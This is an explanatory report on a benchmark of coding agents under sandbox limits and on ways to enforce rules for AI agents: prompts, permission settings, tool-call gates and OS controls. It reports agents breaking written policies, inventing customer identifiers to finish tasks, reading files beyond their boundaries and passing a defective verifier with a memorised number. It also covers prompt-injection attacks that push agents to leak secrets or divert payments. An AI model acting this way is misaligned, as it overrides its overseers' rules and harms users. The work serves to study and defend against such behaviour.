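After the probes confirm that the limits hold, the agent starts its task, and Boundary-Bench measures how much it completes and at what price. *Permission Denied*, a preprint by Davidovich and colleagues, reports the results. Their employer, Accomplish AI, funded the experiment, including all the model use and cloud computing.

### The tasks, the bundles and the two measures

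The experiment tests twelve bundles, each pairing one model with one harness. Three GPT-5.6 models run in Codex, four Claude models run in Claude Code, and xAI's Grok 4.5 runs in xAI's own harness, Grok Build. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 run in Terminus-2, a basic harness from the developers of Terminal-Bench.

The experiment uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as building a C compiler or recovering lost changes in a Git repository. Each task comes with written instructions, a container image, a working reference solution, and a verifier, which is a program that checks the result after the agent stops. Each task has a time limit, ranging from 10 minutes to 3 hours and 20 minutes according to *$A^2E$* (2026), a paper on auditing agents.

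Each of the 12 bundles attempted each of the 89 tasks three times at each of three policy levels: the unrestricted *control*, *non-root*, and *NIST-derived high*, which adds the allowlist, the read-only mounts and the kernel locks. Based on the published averages, the 9,612 trials cost about $10,300.

Benchmark defects can look like agent failures. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May with fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks as Software* how they found the defects, and report that the fixes changed some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Boundary-Bench compares each bundle with itself across levels on the same tasks, so most remaining defects should affect every level equally. The exceptions are defects that appear only when an agent isn't root, such as a verifier that looks for a program only in a location where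 installing it requires root.

All the results come from this one benchmark, and many of its tasks involve installing system software. The payroll agent's overtime fix doesn't, so enforcement would probably hinder it less than the averages suggest. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since come out with new limits on time and hardware and without the tasks that had become too easy, so the losses may differ there.

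Two measures describe what a policy costs:

success change = success rate under the policy − success rate at *control*

relative cost change = (cost under the policy ÷ cost at *control*) − 1

The success change is in percentage points, so a bundle that passes 80% of its trials at *control* and 70% under a policy has a success change of −10 points. Cost means the average price of one pass through all 89 tasks.

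### Success and cost for each bundle

The table orders the bundles by how much success they lost at *NIST-derived high*. The changes compare that level with *control*.

| Model | Success at *control* | Success at *non-root* | Success at *NIST-derived high* | Success change (points) | Cost at *control* | Cost at *NIST-derived high* | Cost change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | $46.20 | $123.49 | +167% |
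| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | −9.7 | $45.59 | $58.88 | +29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | −11.2 | $316.44 | $375.30 | +19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | −11.6 | $123.44 | $164.23 | +33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | −12.3 | $215.26 | $290.11 | +35% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | −15.4 | $19.34 | $26.26 | +36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | −15.7 | $24.60 | $30.27 | +23% |
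| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | −16.5 | $19.82 | $26.63 | +34% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | −17.6 | $30.12 | $39.40 | +31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 | $24.93 | $36.62 | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | −18.0 | $13.28 | $15.41 | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | −18.3 | $113.89 | $138.21 | +21% |

Every bundle completed fewer tasks and cost more at the strictest level, and a buyer would need both measures to compare them. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate, 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%, far more than any other bundle's. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, 18.3 points, but its cost rose by only 21.4%.

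The relative change also leaves out how much each agent cost to begin with. Even after its cost nearly tripled, Grok 4.5 was cheaper than Claude Sonnet 5 and cost a third as much as Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a better choice than any of them at this level, since its success rate was within a percentage point of Grok's and it cost less than half as much.

The *control* scores look normal for this benchmark. They range from 56.9% to 83.9% on Boundary-Bench, and the 22 entries on Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard, last updated on September 3, 2026, range from 58.6% to 87.4%. So there's no sign that the experimental setup itself lowered the agents' scores before the restrictions applied.

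It is hard to tell how much of a bundle's result comes from the model and how much from the harness. Davidovich and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that changes one part and keeps the rest, but only on the cheapest and most expensive bundles on their success-cost frontier. A bundle is on the frontier if no other bundle matches its success for the same money or less. Changing the harness also changes the prompt, the tools and the interface, so even the ablation doesn't isolate a single cause.

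The harness can affect scores a lot. Buchanan and colleagues found that an older model, GPT 5.4, scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2 at the normal time limits. Most of the gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times as long, which suggests that Codex's advantage was mainly speed. The four Terminus-2 bundles in Boundary-Bench all lost more than 15 points at the strictest level, but the experiment can't show whether their models would have lost less in other harnesses.

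Safety filters at the model providers also affected some results. Anthropic and OpenAI screen requests and can refuse them, and they did so in 98 trials across five bundles. Refusals occurred in 28 trials at *control*, 41 at *non-root* and 29 at *NIST-derived high*, so they did not become more common as the policy got stricter. At *control*, they lowered each bundle's success rate by at most 2.2 points. Anthropic also passes some Claude Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 29.9% of all Fable 5 requests in the experiment. The Fable 5 row therefore describes the product a customer gets rather than a single model.

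### Losing root does most of the damage

The twelve bundles lost an average of 12.3 points at *non-root* and 14.3 at *NIST-derived high*. Removing root access therefore accounts for most of the loss, and the remaining restrictions together add about two points.

Four bundles scored slightly higher at the stricter level. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each gained 1.9 points between *non-root* and *NIST-derived high*, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.4. An allowlist and read-only mounts are unlikely to have made these agents better at their work. Claude Fable 5's score at *non-root* had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across its three repetitions, so a gain of 1.9 points could easily be chance.

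Other research supports treating such small differences as noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents repeatedly on a different coding benchmark and found that the score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging three runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that hardware limits alone changed a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points, and advises skepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match. Boundary-Bench keeps each task's hardware limits the same at all three levels, which removes that source of variation. But the order of bundles with similar losses, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, still means very little.

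The two-point drop at *NIST-derived high* may understate how much network limits affect task performance, because that level adds its network, filesystem and kernel restrictions after the agent has already lost root. If a task fails at *non-root* because the agent can't install a program, blocking the download as well doesn't change the score. An allowlist might lower the score by much more than two points if the agent still had root, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test that combination.

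Costs follow a less regular pattern. At *non-root*, MiniMax M3 cost $35.03 and Qwen3.7 Max $29.77, both more than at the strictest level, while Claude Opus 5 cost 1% less than at *control*. The paper doesn't report how much costs varied across repetitions, so it's unclear whether these differences would appear again.

### Separating impossible tasks from hard ones

If a task requires something the policy forbids, every agent will fail it, regardless of the model's ability. Davidovich and colleagues therefore looked for a solvability witness for each task, meaning a solution that passes the task's official check while obeying the policy. They first ran every reference solution at *NIST-derived high*.

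- Fifty reference solutions passed without changes.
- Thirty-two failed, but the researchers wrote new solutions that passed.
- Seven tasks had no solution that obeyed the policy.

Some of the 32 new solutions were simple. The reference solution for `cobol-modernization` installs a COBOL compiler that the verifier never uses, so the new solution skips the installation. The reference solution for `chess-best-move` installs a chess engine, while the new solution searches the position for a move that checkmates immediately.

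Others required much more ingenuity. The `configure-git-webserver` task assumes that the agent can install system packages, create a user account and run a login service as root. The witness instead installs the tools in the workspace and runs its own login service, which accepts the expected user without an account on the machine. An agent would have to think of this workaround during the task and finish before the time limit, so even when a witness shows that a task is possible, it may not be reasonable to expect an agent to complete it.

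The researchers also recorded which restrictions broke each of the 32 reference solutions. Filesystem and privilege limits, which they group together, contributed to 26 failures and the network limit to 17, with both involved in 11. The network limit alone broke six, so an organization that let its agent run as root but restricted its network would still break at least some existing scripts.

Six of the seven impossible tasks require the agent to write to a location that the policy makes read-only. For instance, `build-pov-ray` requires a program in `/usr/local/bin`, and `mailman` requires configuration files in protected system directories. The seventh, `count-dataset-tokens`, requires a file available only from Hugging Face, which the allowlist excludes.

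The six writing tasks should already fail at *non-root*, because only root can write to those places. The published success rates fit this. At that level, each bundle had 21 trials on the seven tasks and passed at most three, which is the number of trials `count-dataset-tokens` had. The loss at *non-root* is therefore large partly because six tasks became impossible.

At the strictest level, Grok 4.5's success rates imply that it passed five trials on the same seven tasks. At most three of those passes could have come from `count-dataset-tokens`, so at least two were on tasks the researchers classify as impossible. Possible explanations include a verifier that accepted an invalid solution, a valid solution the researchers missed, and a gap in one of the limits. A gap would matter most to a security team, and the trial records would be worth checking for one.

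`count-dataset-tokens` has its own confirmed defect, a verifier that checks only whether the answer file contains the number 79586. In 13 trials at the strictest level, the agent submitted that number and passed. The paper describes one of these trials, in which the agent had neither downloaded nor counted anything. The model may have memorized the answer from its training data, but the record isn't enough to prove it.

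### Success and cost on the 82 solvable tasks

Leaving out the seven impossible tasks makes the losses smaller and the differences between bundles clearer. Grok 4.5's loss falls from 7.1 to 2.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's from 18.3 to 13.5. These two bundles still have the smallest and largest losses.

Grok 4.5's cost increase changes much more, from 167% on all 89 tasks to 68% on the 82 solvable ones. Subtracting the published totals gives a cost for the other seven tasks of $1.28 per pass at *control* and $47.85 at the strictest level. About 60% of the bundle's extra spending went to these seven tasks, on which it failed 16 of its 21 trials.

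The same pattern appears in cheaper bundles, such as MiniMax M3, whose cost increase drops from 36% to 5% when the seven tasks are excluded. Among the other bundles, the increases on solvable tasks range from 8% for GLM-5.2 to 36% for Claude Opus 5. An organization could avoid much of the waste by limiting spending on each task or checking whether a task conflicts with the policy before giving it to an agent.

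### Repairing the verifiers

Some agents did what a task asked but were still marked as failing. The `sqlite-with-gcov` task requires building a working copy of the SQLite database program in a workspace directory. At the strictest level, an agent can build it there and make it available to its own account, but the original verifier checked only the places where root's programs are usually found.

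Davidovich and colleagues repaired five verifiers with this kind of defect by letting each one also accept a result in the agent's workspace. They kept the verifiers' other checks and the task instructions unchanged, and used the repaired versions at every level. Accepting the second location is fair because an agent that could write to the usual one gains nothing from having another.

The repairs raised success on only two of the five tasks. On `sqlite-with-gcov`, 80.6% of trials at the strictest level passed with the repaired verifier, compared with 97.2% at *control*. None of the failed trials on `configure-git-webserver` passed after the repair, so those agents probably did not build a working server.

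No trial passed `make-doom-for-mips`, another of the five, even at *control*, so the task can't contribute to the measured loss. Terminal-Bench, however, reports that every task in version 2.1 has been solved. The time limit may explain the difference. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) lists the task among a handful in the previous version on which agents often ran out of time but succeeded reliably without limits.

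### How runs fail

On the 82 solvable tasks, the bundles succeeded in 72.5% of runs at *control*, 66.9% at *non-root* and 65.1% at *NIST-derived high*. The rates for individual bundles average 63.9% at the strictest level. This is about a point lower, most likely because they use the original verifiers. Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failures by when they ended, and the table gives each kind as a share of all runs.

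| Policy level | Ran out of time | Ended with a wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Control* | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| *Non-root* | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| *NIST-derived high* | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

A failed run counts as a timeout if it lasts at least 95% of the allowed time, as an early stop if it is among the shortest tenth of runs on that task, and otherwise as a wrong solution. The remaining 0.4% of runs ended in errors at the model provider or the verifier.

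The agents rarely gave up, and about 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. Removing root access increased both by similar amounts, while the further restrictions increased only timeouts. The added failures in the Codex bundles were mostly wrong solutions, and the four Terminus-2 bundles accounted for most of the added timeouts.

An organization can tolerate timeouts more easily than wrong solutions. The payroll contractor, for example, would notice a timeout at once and could give its agent another hour. If stricter limits produced more wrong solutions, the contractor's review of each rounding rule would matter more.

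Some of the measured loss would probably disappear with longer time limits, although nobody has tested this at *NIST-derived high*. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed trials on version 2.1 ended in timeouts even without security restrictions. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removing the time and memory limits raised scores on the previous version by 5 to 10 points. Most of that gain came from five tasks. Three of them (`caffe-cifar-10`, `train-fasttext` and `make-doom-for-mips`) are also among the 32 that need a new solution under the policy, so agents that were already short of time on these tasks had more work to do.

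When the same bundle passed the same task at both levels, its run at the strictest level also took 13% more time, 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for.

### Predicting where a policy will hurt

The losses were concentrated in the 32 tasks whose reference solutions broke. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% at *control* to 54.5% at *NIST-derived high*. On the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop indistinguishable from noise. The two groups had similar success rates at *control*, so the 32 tasks were not simply harder to begin with.

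Cost also differed between these two groups of tasks. On average, the 32 tasks cost 1.75 times as much at *non-root* as at *control*, and 2.59 times as much at *NIST-derived high*. The other 50 cost 1.18 and 1.14 times as much. These averages weight every combination of bundle and task equally, so a tripling from 10 cents counts as much as a tripling from 10 dollars. The cost of many tasks can therefore more than double while most bundles' total bills rise by less than half.

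An organization can therefore estimate a policy's effect before running an agent. The payroll contractor could run its existing build and test scripts under the agent's account, behind the proxy, which would cost little because it needs no model. If all the scripts work, the policy will probably hinder the agent very little. If a script fails because it installs a package system-wide, the contractor can add the package to the environment in advance.

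The prediction can be wrong, because an agent may choose a blocked route on a task whose reference solution works, or avoid one on a task whose reference solution fails. It is also easier to make for a benchmark with a reference solution for each task. The contractor has scripts for building and testing its software, but none for a change nobody has written yet.

### Two tasks, 100 runs each

Three trials give little information about how much the cost of a single task varies. Davidovich and colleagues therefore ran one of the cheaper bundles, GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, 100 times at *control* and 100 times at *NIST-derived high* on each of two tasks.

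| Task | Success at *control* | Success at *NIST-derived high* | Median cost, relative to *control* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `compile-compcert` (build a C compiler) | 84% | 84% | 2.9 times |
| `caffe-cifar-10` (build an image-recognition library and train a model) | 90% | 29% | 3.0 times |

The cost roughly tripled on both tasks, but success fell sharply on only one. On the other, `compile-compcert`, a company that tracked only completed work wouldn't notice a problem until it saw the bill. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a drop in success doesn't save money.

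The researchers attribute 97% of the increase to workarounds. When the policy blocked the usual installation, the agent built the tools it needed from source code or found substitute data elsewhere. A few runs were very cheap because the agent stopped soon after the first refusal.

The two tasks are not typical. The researchers selected them, both are among the 32 with broken reference solutions, and both involve building large programs. They are also sensitive to hardware and time limits. Anthropic found that agents did much better on `compile-compcert` with more memory, and `caffe-cifar-10` often runs out of time. The tripled cost is therefore more a warning about similar tasks than an estimate for ordinary coding work.

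### What agents do when the policy refuses an action

Davidovich and colleagues also counted blocked actions, meaning individual operations that the environment refused. They combined records from the proxy, the firewall and `sudo` with refusals they could recognize from error messages in the transcripts. They used only trials with a complete record, because a transcript that breaks off could be missing blocked actions. This left 2,051 of the 3,204 trials at *NIST-derived high*. Over the whole experiment, it left only 213 of Grok 4.5's 801 trials, so the counts provide little evidence about that bundle.

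About a third of the complete trials (675) contained at least one refusal.

| Type of limit | Trials with a refusal | Refusals | Refusals per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privilege | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Filesystem | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Network refusals make up 90.5% of the total, mostly because agents retried. An estimated 62% of them were for a destination the proxy had already refused in the same trial. One trial had 171 network refusals, and one destination received 86 repeated attempts. By contrast, no agent repeated an operation that had failed with EROFS ("Read-only file system") or EPERM ("Operation not permitted").

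Some of the repeated requests may not have been the model's choice. Many package installers retry a failed download automatically, and the researchers could not distinguish these retries from the model's own decisions. A refused connection or an HTTP 403 can also come from a temporary fault or from the website itself, so a retry may succeed, whereas a second attempt to write to a read-only filesystem will fail again. A security officer who finds 50 refused requests in the proxy's log should therefore check whether one installer made them all before treating them as an attempted break-in.

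An ordinary user can't write to most system directories even without read-only mounts, so some attempts probably failed on permissions and were counted as privilege refusals. The low filesystem count therefore doesn't show that the mounts had little effect.

Five tasks produced just over half of the refusals. Of the 88 tasks with complete records, 48 had five or fewer refusals each, including 14 with none. Agents encountered a refusal in 14.4% of trials on tasks whose reference solutions still worked, 51.6% on tasks that needed a new solution, and 67.8% on impossible tasks.

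On tasks that needed a new solution, agents passed 66.2% of trials without a refusal and 46.7% of trials with one. This difference does not isolate the effect of being refused, because harder tasks may lead to both more refusals and more failures, and an agent that expects a restriction and avoids it triggers no refusal.

The refusal counts don't measure security either, since a policy could protect data well with very few refusals or badly with thousands. Nobody attacked the agents in this experiment, and most of the refused operations whose purpose is clear from the task descriptions were attempts to fetch software or data for legitimate work. Davidovich and colleagues state that they measured how much the policy reduces performance, not how well it protects anything. To measure protection, somebody would have to repeat the test with invented salaries at each level and count how often the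 data leaked.

### A worked case: `mcmc-sampling-stan`

The task `mcmc-sampling-stan` shows how an agent can get past several restrictions, do the difficult part of the work correctly and still fail. The agent has to install RStan, a package for the statistics language R, and use it to estimate quantities from data by repeated random sampling.

R packages usually come from an archive called CRAN, which is not on the allowlist. In 31 of the 36 trials at *NIST-derived high*, the agent requested the package from CRAN's main servers and received HTTP 403. Agents then tried other copies of the archive and eventually found the package in one of the permitted operating-system repositories.

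The agents installed RStan in their own directories because the system directories were read-only. Each agent then added the package's location to its script, ran the sampling and saved the estimates. The estimates passed the verifier's checks in 34 of the 36 trials.

Every trial still failed. The verifier also starts a new R session and checks that RStan works there. The new session didn't search the agent's private directory, so it couldn't find the package. Davidovich and colleagues had repaired this verifier to look for a version of R in the workspace, but the repair didn't help because the agents had configured only their own scripts and hadn't provided one.

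Whether this should count as a failure depends on whether the user needed only the estimates or also needed RStan for later work. The user would have had the estimates but found RStan missing, and the task does include installing it. At *control*, an agent that installs the package as root automatically makes it available to every program. Under the policy, making it available is a separate step, which none of the twelve bundles included.

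The researchers' own solution adds only a short program to the workspace. It starts R with the right package directory, so any other program that uses it can find RStan. The payroll contractor could face the same problem if its agent installed a library privately, ran the overtime tests successfully and handed over code that failed on every other machine. Rerunning the tests from a different account would reveal the problem.

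## Telling the agent the rules and enforcing them outside it

In most trials of `mcmc-sampling-stan`, the agent began by requesting a package from an archive that the policy blocked. It had no way to know the archive was blocked, because Davidovich and colleagues built the limits into the environment without telling the agents about them. An organization could instead state its rules in the prompt without enforcing them, or it could both state and enforce them. Researchers have tested each approach but have rarely compared them directly.

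### Four places for a rule

If the payroll contractor wants to keep the agent away from the old salary files, it can put that rule in the prompt, in the harness's permission settings, in a gate on tool calls, or in the operating system and network. A gate is a separate program that allows or refuses each tool call the model proposes before the harness carries it out.

| Place | Who can change the rule | If the model errs or injected text deceives it | What the rule can cover |
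|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whoever writes the system prompt, the task or the project's instruction files | Nothing stops the action | Anything people can put into words, including the purpose of the work |
| Harness permission settings | The user, the project's developers or an administrator | The harness refuses calls that match the rule, but not what a permitted script does | Tools, commands and paths that match a pattern |
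| Gate on tool calls | Whoever runs the gate | The gate refuses calls that break its rules, with the same gap for scripts | The content of a call and earlier events, such as whether a customer confirmed a payment |
| Operating system and network | Root, or the network's administrator | The kernel or proxy refuses the operation, whichever program attempts it | Files, programs, accounts and destinations |

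*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code's permission settings work. A rule names a tool and often a pattern, such as any `curl` command. It allows matching calls, refuses them, or makes the harness ask for approval. A rule that refuses a call overrides any rule that allows it. An administrator controls one set of rules, the managed tier, while users and projects can edit the others. Claude Code's sandbox takes its limits from the same rules, so a mistake in the settings can weaken both the permission checks and the sandbox.

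Users can also let another program or service answer permission prompts for them. Fei and colleagues found that these answers could remove deny rules set by the user, but not those in the managed tier. The contractor should therefore have an administrator put the rule about salary files in the managed tier.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* explains that a gate and a sandbox also work with different information. When an agent uploads a report, the gate receives the full text and could refuse one that contains salaries, while the sandbox has only the network destination. The sandbox has better information about files, because the operating system works out which file a path leads to. The gate receives the path as the model wrote it, which might be an alias for a protected file.

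### The reference monitor

Computer security has a much older standard for judging such mechanisms. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It has to be:

- always invoked, so that no program can reach the resource without a check;
- tamper-proof;
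- small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

SP 800-53 has a control for this, AC-25, with the same three requirements. Its parameter specifies which access control policies the monitor enforces. No baseline includes AC-25.

A rule in the prompt is not a reference monitor, because no mechanism checks the action. Harness settings and gates can check every tool call, but not each file that a script opens during one call. The operating system comes closer to a reference monitor, because every program must go through the kernel to open a file and an ordinary user can't alter the kernel. But the Linux kernel is far too large for anyone to analyze completely, so Boundary-Bench's limits would not meet AC-25 either. A proxy with three permitted destinations is much easier to analyze, but it relies on the kernel's firewall to force traffic through it.

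AC-25 is therefore more useful to the contractor as a set of questions than as a requirement to meet in full. The contractor can ask which actions bypass a proposed safeguard, who could switch it off, and whether someone could read all its rules in an afternoon.

### How often agents break stated rules

τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents that work under a written policy. The agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop and can look up and change bookings or orders. Its prompt contains the company's rules, for instance that it must get the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes. The tools enforce only basic validity checks, so a change that breaks the policy usually goes through.

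In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured violations on τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. They gave the policy to an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters and checked each call that changed a booking or order against a coded version of the rules. In the airline domain, 234 of 353 such calls (66.3%) broke a rule, as did 188 of 611 (30.8%) in retail. The airline rate falls to 36.8% if one reads the confirmation rule as allowing a single confirmation to cover a batch of changes.

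*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured results over whole tasks on the original τ-bench. With the policy in its prompt, an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of the airline tasks and 21.2% of the retail tasks, and it broke at least one rule in every successful run. In retail, it broke the rules mostly by inventing identifiers. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the benchmark recorded a success.

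These models are fairly small, and the largest models may follow rules better. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while obeying every safety constraint. The rest include tasks that the agent failed without breaking a constraint. ST-WebAgentBench also tests whether agents follow organizational policies, on websites. According to Davidovich and colleagues, it scores the agent's actions afterwards and doesn't block any of them, so it measures compliance but not the effects of enforcement.

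There is less evidence about coding agents. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations, three models running in the smolagents harness had no violations for creating, changing or deleting files, but their violation rates for reading files ranged from 21.7% to 32.8%. Read-only mounts like those in Boundary-Bench would not prevent such reads. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a classification of coding assistants' failures, lists 221 violations of constraints and instructions, compared with 86 cases of deception. Those counts suggest that such violations are common among failures, but they don't measure how often agents disobey.

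Instructions can still affect what an agent does under attack. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test of five models with a permissive or restrictive system prompt and a fixed or new set of attacks, with 200 trials of each combination per model. Under the fixed attacks, o4-mini made the tool call the attacker wanted in 96% of trials with the permissive prompt and 40.5% with the restrictive one. The user's request changed along with the system prompt, so the restriction may not explain the entire difference. Under the new attacks, o4-mini never made the call with either prompt. Three other models made it so rarely that the test couldn't show whether the restrictive prompt helped.

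A rule that prevents more than half of attacks is worth writing, since it takes only a few words. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the payroll contractor could hardly rely on the rule to protect the salary files.

### Enforcing rules on tool calls

Several research systems restrict what an agent's tools can do. Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads.

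CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the agent's plan from the data it handles. Text the agent reads can supply values for the plan but can't change its steps, and each value carries labels that limit how the agent may use it. If the payroll agent's plan is to read a bug report and correct a module, an instruction in the report to upload the salary files can't add an upload to the plan.

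*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Yu and colleagues give a loss of 3 to 32 points across six configurations, depending on the model. Davidovich and colleagues put token use at 2.8 times normal. The loss in solved tasks might be larger for a coding agent, because its next step often depends on what it has just read.

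Progent keeps the agent's usual design but checks each tool call before it runs. Its rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary software enforces them. People can write the rules, or a language model can generate them from each user's request. In the results that Yu and colleagues cite, hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to zero. Generated rules reduced it to 1.0%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

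Yu and colleagues then ran the generated version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open-weight model and compared it with their own gate, NOMOS.

| Defense | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, generated rules | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent performed much worse here than in its own evaluation. Twelve of the sixteen remaining attacks came from two requests, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". That request doesn't include the recipient's account number, so a rule generated from it can't include one either, and the attacker's account number gets through.

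NOMOS applies a fixed rule from the bank's written policy, which allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. The rule therefore blocks a legitimate payment when the account number appears only in the bill. It also permits payments diverted to someone already in the history, which happened in 8 of 288 attacked runs. Yu and colleagues designed NOMOS, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. With only 16 tasks, the difference between the two gates on harmless work could be due to chance.

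*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts the tools themselves. The MCP servers that supply an agent's extra tools often run with all the user's rights. AgentBound gives each server a manifest, similar to an Android app's permissions, that lists the files, network destinations and other resources the server may use. A separate engine enforces the manifest. If a map search server secretly tried to contact an attacker's address, the engine could block the connection because the address isn't in the manifest.

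Bühler and colleagues generated manifests automatically and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. The delay is negligible, but incorrect manifests could be a bigger problem, since a missing permission would stop legitimate work and an unnecessary one would weaken the protection. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent misuse within the permissions a server has.

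### When another model checks the rules

A gate can also be a language model that reviews each proposed call. Sah and colleagues tested this in *The Verifier Tax* with GPT-OSS-20B and a smaller model, GLM-4-9B, over 2,970 runs. Every agent had the policy in its prompt. A third of the runs had no reviewer. In another third, the model running the agent also reviewed its calls for general correctness. In the rest, the reviewer also had the policy's rules. When the reviewer rejected a call, the agent received an explanation and could try again up to three times.

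Adding a reviewer multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 but barely improved the results. Depending on the model and domain, agents completed 0% to 5.3% of tasks without breaking a rule when they had a reviewer, compared with 0% to 2.6% when they didn't. After the reviewer intervened and explained the problem, agents seldom found a permitted way to finish the task.

Sah and colleagues also report that the reviewer intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden calls in retail. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other data. Their audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of this model's retail runs, but the reviewer with the policy's rules intervened only 157 times in 345 runs. It probably caught most of the violations it could recognize and missed many of the invented identifiers.

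This gate also fails two of AC-25's tests. Nobody can fully analyze a language model's decisions, and after three rejections the system carries out the last proposal anyway. The second problem affected only 28 runs, so it explains little of the poor result, but a gate that can be passed by retrying is a bad choice for protecting salaries.

NOMOS uses a language model only before the agent starts. The model turns the written policy into candidate rules, and ordinary software checks them against the tool descriptions. One candidate required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates for broadly similar defects.

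The finished gate reduced the violation rate among state-changing calls on τ²-bench from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent also became more reliable across repeated attempts at the same task. Enforcement increased the airline agent's success, whereas Boundary-Bench's limits lowered success for all twelve bundles.

One explanation, from *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), is that a forbidden change can leave the database in a state from which the agent can no longer complete the task, so blocking the change keeps a correct result possible. Yu and colleagues report that four hand-written checks in this study raised GPT-4o mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

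A limit's effect on the agent's work therefore depends on what it blocks. Most of the operations refused in Boundary-Bench were reasonable steps toward the goal, such as downloading a compiler, while many of the calls refused on τ²-bench were mistakes. The payroll contractor might see both effects, since a rule against editing existing tests would prevent a bad change, while a package missing from the allowlist would only slow the agent down.

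### What an instruction can cover

Each of these gates needs either a person to turn the rule into something software can check or a second model to interpret it. Many harmful actions are hard to describe in rules that software can check. Suppose the payroll agent, which has an email account for sending test results to the agency, misreads the overtime rules and emails a hundred employees to say they must repay part of their salaries. The account is valid, the recipients are permitted, and the message doesn't change any protected files.

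A mount or firewall would treat this email like any other. A gate could limit the number of recipients or hold each message for approval, but fixed rules couldn't determine whether the claim about overtime was true. If the model is told that the account is only for sending test results to the project lead, it can apply that purpose to situations nobody listed in advance.

An instruction can also include an alternative to a blocked action, which a "permission denied" error does not. The contractor might tell the agent to stop and ask a developer when an existing test looks wrong, instead of leaving it to look for a way around the read-only mount. Stating the limits in advance may prevent some futile attempts, such as repeated requests to a blocked website.

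However, an instruction can fail just when the contractor needs it, because a document that misleads the agent can also make it ignore the instruction. A file permission applies whether or not the model complies. It is also easier to test, because an assessor can check it with a short script, while testing an instruction gives a success rate that may change with the next version of the model.

### Using both

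The two approaches cover different failures, so there is a good case for combining them. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) recommend in *AI-GRACE* that organizations enforce important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation wherever feasible, because the guardrails that inspect text and tool calls may miss something. They also want teams to justify the delay, expense and new failure modes that each extra layer adds. Their framework is a proposal illustrated with a fictional bank, so it doesn't show that combining layers works better in practice.

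*Where Agent Defenses Fail* has experimental evidence on how layers interact, though only from small tests with one model. In some of the tasks, the agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and an attacker's text told it to include a secret. The researchers tried several arrangements:

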